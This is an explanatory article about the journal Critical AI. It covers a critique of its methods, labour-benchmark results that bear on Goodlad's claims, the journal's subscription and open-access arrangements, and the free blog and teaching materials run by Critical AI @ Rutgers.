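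The preprint does use the phrase, asking what methods could "open up these black boxes". It avoids the mistake that usually goes with the phrase, since two of its three lenses look beyond the prompt window. But none of them examines the model's own components, which matters for the lawyer example. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older version in the test, interprets prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained earlier on a different, unpublished dataset. The link between "lawyer" and a man could come partly from that encoder's training, and a researcher who studied only LAION's data would then miss it. Adding a fourth lens for the model's parts and their origins would largely answer the objection.

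A third complaint is that some critics treat an algorithm as a machine that always turns the same input into the same output. Offert and Dhaliwal's main example is *Algorithms of Oppression*, by Safiya Umoja Noble, another of the journal's associate editors. They accept that the injustices Noble describes are structural but question how critics reach that conclusion from a few search results or chatbot answers. Companies constantly test different versions of their products on users, so two critics may not be looking at the same system. Someone else can still download an open model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and repeat an experiment, which is seldom possible with a commercial chatbot.

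Offert and Dhaliwal are better at finding faults than at supplying a method. They recommend closer contact with technical fields and close reading of whole systems, but leave the details to others. They also mistakenly cite an unrelated database benchmark with a similar name as the source for BIG-Bench, a set of tests for language models. Their main point is still sound, but it applies more to the field than to *Critical AI*, since the only article they cite from the journal is Mél Hogan's "The Fumes of AI", from 2.1, and they don't accuse Hogan of relying on single outputs.

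### The 2024 special issue and what models can do now

Goodlad doesn't think the 2024 special issue has gone out of date, as critiques based on particular failures might. In August 2026 she told University of California Press that there was hardly a sentence in it she "would not firmly stand behind". She also said that running AI models often costs considerably more than employing the workers they are supposed to replace, and that the models rarely can replace those workers, "no matter how large the budget for automation".

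The claim about replacing workers is partly testable. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, set to high effort, scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

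These results count against Goodlad's claim, at least for freelance work that clients can hand over as a complete project, because two projects in five is more than "rarely". Goodlad spoke three months before the top score, so she could not have known about it, but "no matter how large the budget" was a strong claim about a technology that was improving quickly. The results also weaken her point about version numbers. Companies may well choose those numbers for effect, but branding does not explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the same index.

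The best model failed on most projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail needs someone to check the work. Besides completing projects, freelancers find clients, work out what they want and take responsibility when something goes wrong. The index therefore doesn't show that AI can replace two freelancers in five. The success rate also doesn't settle Goodlad's point about cost, which depends on how much computing each project used and how much checking it needed.

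Much of what the journal publishes is about questions other than how well models perform. Goodlad argues that language models learn from the forms of words without the meanings people attach to them, so they don't understand language as a reader does. A better score on freelance projects can't settle this, because people disagree about whether doing such work well requires understanding. Similarly, if Fredrikzon's "epistemological indifference" means that a model produces true and false statements by the same process, it could apply equally to a model that rarely makes mistakes.

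Such arguments can be tested when authors use them to make predictions. Anyone who says that models will do skilled work badly because they don't understand language has to explain the freelance results. Goodlad comes close to making a prediction when she says that generative AI relies so heavily on human data workers because it lacks understanding. If companies came to need far fewer of these workers, she would have to change her explanation or the theory behind it.

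Better models could make the journal's concerns about labour and power more urgent. If an agent can do a designer's project as well as the designer, it matters more who owns the agent, whose work trained it and what happens to the designer's income. Salvaggio's website, Cybernetic Forests, includes a similar argument in a summary of one paper, that critics who admit models have improved can sharpen their criticism and still ask what "useful" means, who benefits, and which decisions no longer get a public debate.

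## Subscriptions, free access and the blog

Readers without a university library can read a new issue of *Critical AI* free for a few weeks, but after that they have to pay for most of the journal. In August 2026, Duke's journal page listed a subscription at $30, or $15 an issue, including online reading. New subscribers register with a customer number from the journal's mailing label or a renewal notice.

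Libraries pay a different rate. Duke University Press' *Pricing* page links to a spreadsheet of prices for its humanities and social science journals. Duke University Press' *e-Duke Journals* describes a bundle for libraries with current content from 60 titles in 2026. A librarian would need to check whether the title list includes *Critical AI*. Libraries that buy the bundle keep the current content permanently but can read the back issues only while they subscribe. Institutions can also ask for a 60-day trial. Members of the public could ask a nearby university whether it lets visitors read its online journals on site, as many do.

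### Free weeks and free links

The free period has no fixed length. In January 2025 *Critical AI* asked its Mastodon followers to share the new issue because free access "disappears after the first few weeks". When Critical AI @ Rutgers announced issue 4.1 in summer 2026, it called the period "limited" and gave no end date. Older issues are sometimes free too. All of issue 2.1 was open in October 2024, six months after it came out. The easiest way to catch the free period is to sign up for Duke's email alerts for new issues.

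Each author gets a link that opens their article free for three months and can share it with friends and colleagues, according to Duke University Press' *Share Your Article*. Once the link expires, even the author needs a subscription to read the published version online, according to the press' *FAQ for Journals Authors, Editors and Contributors*. Contributors get 40% off a printed copy of their issue.

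The most lasting free version is usually the accepted manuscript, the author's final text before typesetting. Duke lets authors post this immediately on a personal website or in a university or other nonprofit repository, as long as they link to the published article. They may not post the published PDF. Searching for an article's title may turn up a free copy if its author has posted one.

Duke prefers authors to share links rather than files, because libraries consider usage figures when deciding what to keep buying. The journal is also concerned about library subscriptions, and when it announces free issues, it usually asks readers to get their library to subscribe.

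### Open-access articles

The special series on virtuality and embodiment should stay free, since Joubin's call for papers describes it as an "Open Access special cluster". It is the only one of the four special series known to have been announced as open access.

Unlike many publishers, Duke University Press doesn't charge authors for open access. It doesn't explain in its public policies who covers the cost when a subscription journal makes some of its articles open.

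The copyright terms for Joubin's series are also unclear. In Duke's open-access journals, authors keep the copyright, and a Creative Commons licence lets anyone share the unaltered article noncommercially. In its subscription journals, the Press or the journal's sponsor usually holds the copyright. Joubin's series is open access but appears in a subscription journal, and the call names no licence. Anyone hoping to translate or reprint an article should ask Duke first.

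### The paywall and the public

A paywall is awkward for a journal meant to inform citizens outside universities. Thirty dollars a year is cheap for an academic journal, and a teacher or journalist who follows AI closely might well pay it. But people outside universities often want a single article that somebody has mentioned, and they may not hear of it until months after publication, when the free weeks are over.

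The journal still needs income, and charging authors would be worse for *Critical AI* than charging readers, because it wants contributions from artists, community organisers and others who have no research grant to cover a fee. Duke University Press similarly argues that scholars in the humanities and social sciences get little outside funding, so it looks for open-access models that don't charge them. It has found no single model that works for every publication.

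Duke has nonetheless opened some of its journals. Duke University Press' *Browse Open-Access Initiatives and Publications* lists several, including *Critical Times* and *Environmental Humanities*, whose subjects are close to those of *Critical AI*. Another, *Demography*, uses a model called Subscribe to Open, in which libraries keep paying and the publisher opens the journal to everyone if enough of them do. That model probably suits an established journal better than one in its fourth year, which has fewer subscribing libraries. But *Critical Times* and *Environmental Humanities* show that a humanities journal at Duke can be open. For now, *Critical AI*'s best reply to the criticism is the amount of material that it and the Rutgers initiative give away.

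### The blog

Critical AI @ Rutgers runs a free blog, where Rutgers faculty and students and scholars from many fields post research, reviews and commentary. Its Guest Forum publishes opinion pieces. In March 2025, Ricky D. Crano, a lecturer in film and media studies and a member of the journal's advisory board, wrote one about AI-related changes in how universities run. The blog also posts calls for papers, including Joubin's in February 2026, and "sneak previews" of articles and book reviews from forthcoming issues.

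The blog also has recordings of the initiative's events, going back to the 2021 workshops with the Australian National University. These are a fair substitute for some of the journal, because members of its boards often speak. Critical AI's *Events* (2021), a page the initiative has kept updating, lists the programmes. At a symposium for librarians in September 2024, speakers discussed the future of undergraduate research, how people look for information, and the history of teaching machines. In May 2025, Vukosi Marivate and Happy Buzaaba talked about adapting language models to African languages with little data.

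The day after that talk, the initiative held the "DiscoTECH" at the Rutgers art museum. It was a kind of science fair with music and art, where visitors could question student researchers and artists about AI. The artist Molly Crabapple gave the main lecture. Entry was free, and the organisers invited neighbours and children. An event like this can reach people who would never read an academic journal, even a free one, but only if they live near New Brunswick, New Jersey.

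### From blog post to journal article

Conrad discussed a proposed bill of rights for teachers and students with Kansas and Missouri educators at a meeting in June 2023. The blog published the article as a preview on 17 July, ahead of its planned publication in the journal the following February. According to eCampus News' *Author outlines a ‘Bill of Rights’ for AI in education* (2023), Conrad said the editors "were keen to get it out so that it could be helpful" while people were discussing AI in education.

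The issue came out late, and the Critical AI Literacy Institute's *Research* reading list dates the journal version to April 2024. The preview gave readers the article nine months earlier. Many teachers spent the first full school year after ChatGPT's release working out what to allow in class, and publication in April would have been too late for most of them.

NORRAG, an international education network, republished Conrad's free blog post that November. In May 2024, a month after the journal version appeared, a task force of fourteen people produced *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators* (Amendola, Bass and colleagues, 2024), which cites the July 2023 blog post rather than the journal article. The task force may have done most of its reading before the article came out, or it may have wanted a source that every teacher could open.

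The preview was already a finished essay. Conrad thanks the editorial team for feedback on several drafts, a footnote mentions a report that came out during copy-editing, and the text refers to "this special issue". It isn't clear whether outside reviewers had approved the article by then, and feedback from a journal's own editors is not the same as peer review. It is safer to compare a preview with the final version, if available, before quoting it.

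Conrad's subject was unusually urgent, so other previews may matter less. The editors also preview other kinds of writing. In March 2025, the blog published Myers's review of *TextGenEd* before the issue it was written for came out.

### Free teaching materials

The initiative's main free resource for teachers is *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, an online document with many authors. Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger wrote the first draft in 2023 with a Rutgers advisory council on AI. Critical AI @ Rutgers now maintains the document with the journal's editorial team. Its six parts run from an explanation of AI, through the harms it attributes to generative systems, to advice on assignments and a list of further resources. The authors revised it for autumn 2025 and were working on another update for autumn 2026.

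The initiative recommends *Critical AI Literacies: A Guide for Students* as an ice-breaker for class discussion. There is also a "starter kit" of slides from past workshops for teachers.

Design Justice Labs is a related web platform with resources for both groups. It aims to have students approach new technologies as researchers, not simply as users. Critical AI @ Rutgers describes these resources as peer reviewed and open access, which makes them unusual among the free material.

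| Material | Cost to readers | Peer reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | Free for a few weeks, then by subscription | Yes |
| Joubin's special series | Free | Yes, under Duke's rules for journal articles |
| Blog previews | Free | Not known at the time of posting |
| Other blog posts | Free | Not known |
| Teaching guide and student guide | Free | Not known |
| Design Justice Labs | Free | Yes, according to the initiative |

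The lack of peer review matters more for the teaching guide than for the opinion pieces, which nobody expects to be peer reviewed. The guide makes many factual claims about energy use, bias and copyright, and teachers may pass them on to students as settled. Bender did advise on an early draft, and the guide cites sources for most of its claims, so a careful teacher can check them.

### An exercise on citation

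One exercise in the guide asks students what citations are for. The teacher starts with a definition from the Association of College and Research Libraries, a US librarians' body, which describes information literacy as a process of "inquiry, discovery, and serendipity". Students discuss how treating research as a process differs from treating it as a product, and why lucky finds should matter. They then consider the practical and ethical reasons for citing sources, and compare Wikipedia or a peer-reviewed article with a chatbot's answer.

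The guide's last step links to the journal's interview with Costanza-Chock, who recommends talking repeatedly about where knowledge comes from, for example by saying "here's this time and place where I learned this thing." Students have to work out how that habit relates to formal citation rules. This is a good question because it presents footnotes as a way to credit people, and many students know them only as a way to avoid losing marks.

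The exercise follows a passage arguing that chatbots are not search engines and cannot reliably show where their text came from. That argument was already too simple by autumn 2025, when several chatbots could search the web and link to the pages they found. The guide does acknowledge that search engines and generative AI had become hard to tell apart. A teacher using the exercise today could both illustrate and test the argument by having students open a chatbot's links and check whether the pages support its answer.

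Elsewhere the guide cites the journal more conventionally, with authors and dates in parentheses. It cites an article by Stone, Goodlad and Sammons for the claim that OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice when it built chatbots that call themselves "I", and it refers readers to Goodlad and Stone's 2024 introduction for a fuller account of generative AI's harms. The free guide gives their conclusions, but the full arguments are in a subscription journal. A teacher without a subscription can still run the citation exercise, since the guide quotes the line from Costanza-Chock that the exercise depends on. But the teacher may have to pay $30 to learn what the good practice was and who had agreed on it.
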